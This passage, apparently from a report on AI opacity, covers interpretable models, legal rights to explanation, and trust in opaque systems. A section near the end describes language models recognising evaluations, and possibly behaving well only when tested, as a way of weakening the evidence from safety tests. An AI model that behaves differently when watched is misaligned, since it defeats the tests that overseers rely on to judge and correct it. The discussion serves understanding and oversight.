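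Lo (2022) concludes in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning* that insiders would have no distinct advantage in understanding a model if auditors had equal access to the training process. Lo compares trained models with ordinary software. The programmers who wrote a large program understand its code much better than outsiders do, but the meaning of trained parameters is obscure even to the people who trained them. Insiders' advantage is knowing how they collected the data, which type of model they chose and how they configured it.

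This is somewhat too optimistic, because a large developer also has experience from many failed training runs and the hardware to repeat them. But it explains why publishing the weights of Kimi K3 mostly gives outsiders the chance to study what its developer doesn't understand either.

### Choosing a model that people can read

A developer can also choose opacity by building a complicated model where a simple one would work. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers often do this, and that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is frequently a myth. Her argument mainly concerns structured data (tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of previous convictions). She finds that when such data is carefully prepared, neural networks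 and other complex methods often do no better than short lists of rules or simple points systems.

The best-known example is COMPAS, the proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes its main version, which uses 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison, and gives scores from 1 to 10. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for a transparent alternative using records from Broward County, Florida. Their program, CORELS, produced this complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

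- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rule lists of this kind were right 66.5% of the time on people outside the training data, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. The difference is too small to matter, so COMPAS's secret formula and more than 130 questions did not make it more accurate than the rule lists.

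Other researchers have found similar results. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, COMPAS reached 65% accuracy on the same kind of data, and logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 68%. People with no special training reached 64% after reading short descriptions of the defendants and learning after each guess whether it was right. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a review of the field, found that logistic regression performs about as well as more complex methods.

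The rule list looks simple enough to have been written by hand, but finding it was a hard computational problem. CORELS minimises the percentage of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. Suppose the penalty is one percentage point, and the best list so far has three rules and gets 34% of people wrong, for a total of 37. An unfinished list has two rules that already misclassify 36% of people, for a total of 38. Adding more rules can't correct those errors, because each person gets the prediction of the first rule that fits, so CORELS can discard this list and every longer list that begins with it. With shortcuts like this, CORELS took under a minute to find the best list for the Florida data and prove that no better one could be built from the rules it considered.

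Short rules have practical advantages too. If clerks have a 1% chance of error on each answer they enter, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three answers. A judge can also see what a short list leaves out. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges who use it don't know this.

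Readers can also see what is wrong with the list. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with three prior offences. A defence lawyer could spot this in seconds and object, and might well succeed, since an interpretable model is not necessarily fair. The same pattern in a secret formula could go unnoticed for years.

### Why not explain the black box afterwards?

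The usual alternative is to keep the complicated model and build a second, simpler one to explain it. Rudin objects that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, people could use it instead of the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether the explanation is right in their case.

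A simple model fitted to imitate another can also match its outputs for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. The simple model could then predict the scores quite well using race, although COMPAS never used it. Outsiders could not settle whether COMPAS was fair while its formula was secret. Even if Rudin is right, COMPAS could still be unfair, since a formula can harm a group without mentioning it.

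Rudin also argues that good simple models are likely to exist in many fields, because a finite data set usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy. If those models are numerous and varied enough, at least one is probably simple enough for people to understand. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Either rule would hurt firms that charge for each prediction, because few customers would pay for a short list of rules.

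### How far Rudin's argument reaches

The recidivism result may not hold where the data are more informative. Every method gets about a third of the cases wrong, which suggests that the records contain too little information about who will be arrested for a complicated model to do better. But Rudin gives other examples. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results also helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions. In a 2018 competition on credit risk, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an interpretable model did just as well and won a prize.

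Another objection is that interpretable models can take more computing and more expert work than black boxes, and that many organisations lack people who can build them. Rudin accepts both points. The extra work seems well worth it for a decision about prison, but probably not for choosing which film to recommend.

Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. The final sum is easy to follow, and it is the network's actual computation rather than an explanation added afterwards. However, the network also learned how to measure similarity, and why it scores two throats as alike remains opaque.

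The argument doesn't carry over directly to language models. Their input is text, in which the meaning of a word depends on those around it, and training has to discover the useful features. Their output can be any text, rather than one of two answers. Nobody has a list of rules that can translate a letter or correct a program nearly as well as a language model, so a developer who wants those abilities can't simply choose a readable substitute. Training the network to be sparse makes it easier to read, but so far has also made it less capable. Sarkar (2022) suggests in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that explaining models may become intractable as they grow.

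Rudin's argument still applies to how people use language models. If a bank feeds its 40-entry loan forms to a chatbot and asks it to approve or refuse them, the data are still a table, and a points system may be just as accurate. The bank can't excuse failing to explain a refusal by saying that nobody understands language models, because it didn't have to use one.

### Whether inscrutability is a fallacy

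In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), Joshua Kroll, then at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable, because someone built it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use. In Kroll's view, people who call a system impossible to understand are looking too closely at its machinery. They can instead ask what its makers designed it to do, what those makers assumed, how they tested it and how it affects people.

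Aircraft engineers start from properties that must always hold, such as that moving a control moves the corresponding surface on the wing. From this property they derive the requirement that several motors should be able to move the surface, so that it still moves if one motor fails. They then test whether the aircraft meets the requirement. An inspector can review the requirements and tests without following every calculation in the flight computer.

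Kroll also discusses a lending model that learns to use the quality of applicants' clothes. People who dress well may have higher incomes, but good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could dress up to deceive the model. A proper review should reject the model, however accurate it is on past data. Kroll calls it "malpractice" when a company skips such a review and later pleads that its system is a mystery.

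Kroll's argument about responsibility is convincing. A company that can't explain its model still knows that it chose to use it, and can say what evidence it had that the model was fit for the job. Testing can also uncover faults that nobody found by reading the weights. But Kroll also claims that people can always examine and explain a system's mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center published its 432-parameter network, knows exactly what it is for and has measured its accuracy, and still can't fully explain how it works, for reasons other than power or laziness.

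The method also depends on a specification. Engineers can state that a control must move a surface, but a developer can't state what counts as a good reply to every possible request. Tests of a language model cover a tiny sample of the prompts people will give it. Even a narrow medical system went wrong in this way. Rudin cites a network that read chest X-rays and had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on images from one type of machine. It could pass every test on images from the same hospitals and then fail elsewhere. Kroll would reply, correctly, that careful validation includes images from other hospitals, but someone first has to realize which differences matter.

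### A credit score in Vienna

The difference between secrecy and ignorance matters when the law requires an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such a requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like this one. The agency replied that it had already told CK enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

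The information it had given her was not much use. It gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, which doesn't explain a result unless one also knows the values. There were also signs that the information was wrong, because her score indicated very good credit, whereas the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

The Vienna court that had to enforce her rights asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed the data about her that the agency had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert said the agency should also supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check all this.

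The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. A full record of a forward pass would fail for the same reason. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far the result would have changed if their data had been different.

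A company that claims a trade secret must now show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much of it the person may see. National law can't make it a rule to deny access when a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision did. The Court left the outcome of CK's dispute to the Austrian judges.

The obstacle in this case was secrecy. The expert's list depends on the agency having a formula with identifiable factors whose values it could look up. The case therefore didn't test what a company must do when it has nothing to hide but doesn't know the answer. A bank using a neural network could still report that £4,000 less debt would have changed its decision, because it could find this out by running the network a few more times. It is an open question whether that would be enough if nobody could state the principles the network applies. Rudin doubts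 that such statements are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest helpful change can differ from person to person, and partly because the statements don't show how to account for facts the model never received.

### A wider right, and when it starts

Article 86 of the EU AI Act creates a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision in CK's case, the right also applies when a human takes part in the decision. The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

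Under the original timetable, Article 86 of the EU AI Act would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the listed systems as 2 December 2027. Most of the postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so a lawyer could argue that the right it grants already exists. But that right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define and govern these systems were postponed. Until a court or an amendment settles the matter, December 2027 is the safer date to rely on.

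The main obstacle to complying with Article 86 will often be cost. An employer can explain that software ranked the applicants, that a manager interviewed the top ten, and that missing qualifications counted most, without knowing what any neuron does. To do this, it has to pay for records, trained staff and perhaps some extra tests. Secrecy may also be an obstacle if the employer bought the software, because the supplier may refuse to say which factors matter. Ignorance of how the model works internally becomes the obstacle only if "the main elements of the decision" include the model's internal reasons, which the wording doesn't clearly require.

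### False facts about real people

The privacy organisation noyb, based in Vienna, has brought complaints in which developers' ignorance plays a larger part. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that this would also block other information about them. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not properly disclosed what data it held about the person or where the data came from.

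In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him that he was serving 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

OpenAI's position on correction is at least partly true of the technology. A clerk can correct a birthday in a database by changing one field, but a language model's answer depends on a great many weights that also affect other answers. Nobody has a reliable way to change every false statement a model might make about one person without side effects. If the model is guessing because it wrongly treats the name as familiar, as in the "Michael Batkin" experiment, there may be no stored date to correct. Researchers understand that mechanism in outline, but this doesn't let them guarantee that the next answer will be correct.

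However, OpenAI could address some of the complaints without understanding the model's weights. It could search its training data for a person's name, at some cost, and disclose what it found, if it were willing. It could also have ChatGPT refuse to state birthdays or criminal records unless it had looked them up in a source, though that would make the product less convenient.

Regulators have been slow to decide which of these measures the law requires. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart, which oversees OpenAI's European business, in September 2024. The Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025, when noyb filed the second.

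## Relying on systems that nobody fully understands

A court can make a company disclose only what the company knows about its model. Doctors, banks and engineers who use such a model still have to decide whether to act on answers that nobody can fully explain. That decision should depend mostly on how much other evidence they have that the answers are right, and how much harm a wrong answer could do before anyone noticed.

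### Trusting a process without following it

Philosophers first faced this question with computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that no person could check every step of a large simulation, but argue that scientists can still have good reason to believe its results. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine may have made a good cup only by chance.

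Goldman did not require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want scientists to have reasons for thinking so, and describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations behind it, and validation compares its results with the world.
- Robustness. Models with different structures should give the same result, as when researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which tracked individual people.
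- A history of successes and failures.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak evidence on its own.

These sources justify less trust in a neural network than in a simulation. There is no equation for who will repay a loan, so a bank has nothing to verify its lending network against and must rely mostly on validation. Agreement between networks may also be weak evidence if they were trained on the same flawed records.

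Validation works best for common mistakes. If a system makes no errors on 10,000 randomly chosen cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3 in 10,000, provided that future cases resemble the tested ones. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million error-free cases.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In medicine, statistical methods often do better than doctors. London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals nevertheless routinely overestimate their own judgment. London also argues that a good explanation matters less in medicine than careful testing. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for half a century without being sure why it stabilises mood, while some plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long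 removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

This is a strong argument, but the tests have to match how the system will be used. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, which was true in the records because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A trial of the hospital's decisions could also have exposed the problem, but only by putting patients at risk.

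### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often use a network to understand a disease or a society, not the network itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle to this understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent.

A very simple model can have this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were the other kind. The coins ended up segregated. Anyone can follow this procedure, but the model couldn't explain segregation in real cities until researchers had evidence that people's preferences about neighbours affect where they move.

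Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network does | Performance | Evidence linking it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies melanoma from photographs of moles | Better than dermatologists | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a guide to cancer |
| Predicts 78 medical conditions from patients' records | 15% more accurate than earlier methods | Mixed, because it seems partly to track which tests doctors ordered |
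| Infers sexual orientation from photographs | Right for 91% of pairs of men, with five photographs of each | Weak, because it may rely on grooming and on how people pose for dating sites |

The melanoma network can help doctors understand which moles are dangerous, while the orientation network provides little support for its makers' theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. The two networks are equally opaque, so opacity can't explain this difference.

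However, the medical evidence about moles helps only if the network responds to the mole and not to something else in the picture. Checking this requires some information about the network itself. Sullivan suggests methods that highlight the influential parts of an image, although these give only a rough indication. Sullivan later argued in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that when a mistake would do more harm, people should demand both more outside evidence and more transparency about how the model reaches its conclusions.

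### Whether accuracy gives a doctor knowledge

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return may not know that the prediction is true, even if it is true and the system is reliable. The system could be malfunctioning, the doctor can't check its output, and a great deal depends on the answer, so from the doctor's perspective the belief could easily have been false. Similarly, someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment has a true belief about the time only by luck.

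This conclusion is compatible with computational reliabilism. That view concerns when a belief is justified, and a justified belief can still fall short of knowledge. The argument also depends on how easily a malfunction could go unnoticed. Doctors can't inspect a blood analyser either, but laboratories regularly test it on samples with known values. A hospital could likewise test its AI system every morning on past patients with known outcomes. These tests would catch a general breakdown, but they wouldn't show whether the system was wrong about a patient seen that day.

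An explanation might reveal that mistake. *Critical Engagement* argues that transparency lets doctors assess a system's reasons as they would a colleague's. Holm (2023) also argues that clinicians need an explanation of an output and that validation by established standards is not enough.

How much explanations help depends on what doctors do with them. Suppose an opaque system is right 95% of the time and doctors always follow it. A readable system is right 92% of the time, but its explanations let doctors correct half of its mistakes, which raises accuracy to 96%. If the doctors also wrongly reject 5% of its correct answers, accuracy falls to 91.4%. The explanations must also be faithful, since a convincing but false one could make doctors more confident in a mistake.

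Patients may want an explanation even if it doesn't improve accuracy. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis, out of respect for the patient's dignity and autonomy. But refusing to use a better system can harm patients. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* suggests that a doctor could, in principle, be liable for not using one that would have prevented a misdiagnosis. *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* proposes a workable compromise, in which hospitals judge each system by the risks of using it and treat the riskiest uses as experiments.

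### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the clearest case where it hardly matters that the system producing a result is opaque. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is too long for any human to read in full. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

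Readers can trust this proof without trusting Claude. A small program called the kernel accepts a statement only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier results. Roughly, if the proof has already established "A" and "A implies B", the kernel accepts "B". If either is missing, it rejects the step, whoever wrote it. The organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library checked the proof with several independent programs, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of these programs come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument.

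Duede and Davey (2025) argue in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that such a checker gives people mathematical knowledge even if the machine that found the proof is entirely opaque and the proof is too long to survey. People still need grounds for trusting the checker, but it is a small program they can study, and they don't have to explain the language model.

Only some of the results in OpenAI's October 2026 release have this protection. OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by the repository's count, about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three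 manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A checker would reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign, but readers have to find such errors themselves in the results without Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

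A checker also can't verify that a theorem means what people think it means. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program works, but states only that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this. The statement should also have required the output to contain all the original items.

Similar gaps have appeared in AI mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, appears to solve the problem but doesn't match the accompanying paper. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, says the company's Lean proof about another prize problem establishes only a weak form of the result, which the official problem statement excludes. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean organisations certified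 both the statement and the proof.

Few other tasks can be checked the way a proof can, because such a check requires an exact definition of success and evidence that a computer can test against it. There is no exact definition of a good chatbot reply. A bank can define a good loan as one that the borrower repays, but it has to wait years to see whether that happens, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In Durán and Formanek's terms, a proof checker performs verification, while most uses of AI need validation, which requires observing the world.

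People can still rely on an opaque model for ideas and check them in another way. In 2021, researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, and three geometric quantities mattered most to its predictions. Mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, then corrected it after finding counterexamples. Their proof of the corrected version doesn't depend on the network.

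### People are opaque too

Søgaard's doctor justifies a diagnosis by pointing to a patch on an X-ray. Others can assess that reason, but because nobody can read the doctor's neurons, neither the doctor nor the patient can confirm that the patch led to the diagnosis. People are often wrong about what led to their own judgments. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to prefer the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason.

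*What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* says that doctors should be able to trace the steps of a diagnosis, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. The stocking experiment shows why a reconstruction may not match the original reasoning. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics apply a double standard when they expect more transparency from algorithms than people can provide. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that bureaucracies also create the kind of opacity Humphreys defined.

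The charge of a double standard is fair to the extent that critics compare AI systems with an imaginary person who always knows their own reasons. Running thousands of controlled tests is also much easier on a model than on a doctor. Still, there are good grounds for treating AI systems and people differently.

People have similar brains and senses, which helps them anticipate one another's mistakes. A radiologist may overlook a shadow but would be very unlikely to diagnose a disease from the word "portable" printed on the X-ray, as Rudin's network did. We can also infer more from a person's success on one task than from a network's, because we have long experience of how human abilities go together.

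Doctors and AI systems also differ in accountability. A doctor can explain a mistake to an inquiry, lose a licence or feel remorse. When a doctor relies on an AI system, *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* asks whether the blame for an error belongs to the doctor, the hospital, the designers or the algorithm. The law can assign responsibility to people and companies, but it is more reasonable for them to accept it when they have some way to check the output. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, for example, the company's staff took responsibility for the correctness of AI-generated proofs that they had helped to formalise in Lean.

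A model's mistake can also reach far more patients than one doctor's. HealthExec quotes a paper arguing that the harm from a doctor's mistake is limited because each doctor decides individually. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors independently has a 2% chance of believing the wrong dose is right, and each treats 100 patients. About 20 doctors will be wrong, and about 2,000 patients will get the wrong dose. If all the doctors instead follow one model with the same 2% chance of error, usually nobody gets the wrong dose, but there is a 2% chance that all 100,000 patients do. The average harm is the same, but the worst case is far worse. Asking a second copy of the model wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistake. But the developer could correct every copy at once, whereas the 20 doctors would each have to learn of their mistake.

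### Steam engines, ether and aspirin

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. Hyperdimensional disagrees, because people used steam engines long before they understood them. Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712, more than a century before scientists developed thermodynamics. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics such as ether since the 1840s, but researchers still don't fully understand how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main effect only in 1971.

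These examples show that people have relied on things they didn't understand, but not that doing so is safe. Steam boilers exploded and anaesthetics killed patients while people learned to use them. The examples also differ from neural networks in what people failed to understand. Newcomen lacked a theory of heat but knew what every valve and piston was for, whereas AI developers know all the rules of the computation but not what most of the parts do. Aspirin is more like a neural network, because chemists could make it without knowing how it worked in the body, but it has only a handful of effects to test.

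Animal breeding may be the best precedent. People bred dogs to guard and herd for thousands of years without knowing how a dog's brain produces either behaviour. They selected dogs for how they behaved, much as developers reward a model's outputs. But a dog that never steals food in front of its owner may do so when the owner leaves the room.

### When a system can recognise a test

Aspirin has the same chemistry in a clinical trial as in ordinary use, but a system that can distinguish tests from real use might behave differently in each. Good test results are then weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. People had written that software to cheat, and investigators could find the instructions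 in its code. A neural network could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and nobody could discover this just by reading the weights.

By 2025, language models could to some extent tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from both. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognising a test doesn't mean that a model will behave differently in it. But if training rewards good behaviour only in situations that a model can recognise as tests, a model that behaves well only when tested gets the same reward as one that always behaves well.

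Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault that makes it misbehave in one task out of 100. If it can't recognise tests, 1,000 tests without misbehaviour reduce that chance to about one in 200,000. If it recognises 99% of the tests and behaves well in those, only ten of the 1,000 tests provide any evidence about the fault, and the chance falls only to about 9%. Running more tests of the same kind helps much less than making the tests harder to recognise.

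Investigators exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by testing its cars on ordinary roads, and developers can similarly monitor AI systems in real use. Such monitoring works well if the early failures are minor, but it is less reassuring if a single failure could be disastrous, or if models become harder to monitor, as AISI has reported.

Looking inside a model could provide evidence that does not depend on hiding from the model that it is being tested. Researchers could search for a feature that represents "this is a test", suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Worse behaviour would reveal a problem that ordinary tests would miss, but unchanged behaviour would not rule one out, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong feature or only one of several. Interpretability can therefore strengthen a safety case long before anyone can explain a whole model, but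 present methods can't guarantee that nothing dangerous remains.

People can also limit what a system may do without their approval. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an opaque system that wrongly identifies an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard reviews the video first, the mistake may do no harm, but if the same system controls a weapon, people may not be able to stop it in time. Wood and Rebera argue that well-trained human judgment can make it responsible to use some opaque systems. They also warn that human supervisors may be too slow or trust the machine too readily, so a developer needs to test the supervisors too, including with unexpected mistakes.

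## Public statements that AI is a mystery, or no longer one

Few people who rely on an AI system see its test results. They hear about how well it is understood mostly from executives, investors and journalists. Some call AI a mystery, and others say that researchers have solved the mystery or soon will. Many of these statements are true in one sense of "understand" and false in another, and the speakers seldom say which they mean.

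| What a person might understand | How far experts understand it in a leading language model |
|---|---|
| How the developer built and trained the model | Almost completely, inside the company |
| Why the model gave a particular answer | Partly, for selected answers |
| How it learned an ability from its training data | In outline at best |
| What it will do in new situations | Partly, mostly from tests |
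| What effects it will have on the world | Poorly |

### The program that "taught itself" Bengali

On 16 April 2023, the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast an interview with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google had released its chatbot Bard a month earlier to compete with Microsoft, so Pichai had reason to make the technology sound both impressive and carefully managed. According to Rev's *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*, Pichai said that people in the field call one aspect of it a black box, and that "you can't quite tell why it said this" or why it made a mistake. He added that researchers had some ideas and were getting better at this. His claim that people can't quite tell why a model gives a particular answer was true in 2023 and is still true of most answers.

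The interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked why Google had nevertheless turned the system loose on society. Pichai replied that he didn't think anyone fully understood the human mind either. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reports that the linguist Emily Bender called this a "rhetorical sleight of hand", because companies don't turn human minds loose on society. Her objection is fair because Pelley had asked about a company's decision to release a product, though the comparison may show that people can rely on things they only partly understand.

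The broadcast put Pichai's remark straight after a surprising example. The narrator said that a Google program had adapted "on its own" after someone prompted it in the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, then said that with very little prompting it could translate "all of Bengali". Viewers next heard Pichai say that there was "an aspect of this" that people call a black box. They could easily conclude that the program had learned a language that was absent from its training data, and that nobody knew how.

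The program was PaLM, the language model behind Bard, and the claim about it had become exaggerated by the time it aired. According to BuzzFeed News, Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. The full training data was 780 billion tokens, so about 200 million were Bengali. Even at five tokens per word, that is equivalent to 400 novels of 100,000 words each.

When Pichai demonstrated PaLM at Google's developer conference in 2022, he said that it had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English", meaning sentences paired with their translations. He did not say that it had seen no Bengali. The following April, the 60 Minutes narrator said that the system had not been trained in the language at all. Quartz then reported that Manyika had discussed how the system taught itself Bengali "even though it wasn't trained to know the language", although in the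 broadcast the narrator, not Manyika, had made the claim about training. TheBlaze's headline, *Google CEO admits he doesn't 'fully understand' how his AI works*, continues "after it taught itself a new language", which no longer distinguishes between reading a language and translating it.

Soon after the broadcast, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that PaLM's training data included Bengali. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied this. The spokesperson said Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate or answer questions.

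Even Pichai's original claim turned out to be wrong. A month after the broadcast, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), two of whom had Google addresses, reported in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* that they had searched PaLM's training data for translations included by accident. They counted 826,933 stretches of text in Bengali and 43,046 pairs of matching Bengali and English texts. A program found the pairs, so some will be mistakes, but even if nine in ten were wrong, more than 4,000 would remain. The search found translations for all 44 languages it covered.

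These translations explain only part of PaLM's ability to translate. Briakou and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the model with and without the translation pairs they had found. Removing the pairs from a version with 1 billion parameters lowered its average score for translating widely used languages into English by 7.4 points on BLEU, a common scale from 0 to 100. In a version with 8 billion parameters, the loss was around 2 to 3 points in several of the tests. PaLM has 540 billion parameters, so it may well have learned much of its translation from separate texts in each language. How a model learns to translate from such texts is a real question about training-opacity, and a more interesting one than how a machine could learn a language from nothing.

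Mitchell also accused Google of choosing to remain ignorant of its training data. Anyone with access to the data could have checked the claim about parallel sentences by searching for some, but the public could not because Google kept the data secret.

### What Altman, Hinton and Amodei admitted

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar admission on 30 May 2024, when he spoke by video link to Nicholas Thompson, the head of The Atlantic, at AI for Good, a United Nations summit in Geneva. Thompson asked how GPT works, and Altman replied, "We certainly have not solved interpretability" (Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*, 2024). Inquirer's headline, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works*, is much broader than his statement. OpenAI understands how it designs and trains its models, and could not keep improving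 them otherwise, but it lacks an account of the computations that training produces.

Altman's wording was accurate and did OpenAI little harm. As the head of a company that sells these models, he had an interest in sounding candid about safety without suggesting that customers should stop using them, and describing an unsolved research problem served that interest better than describing a dangerous product would have.

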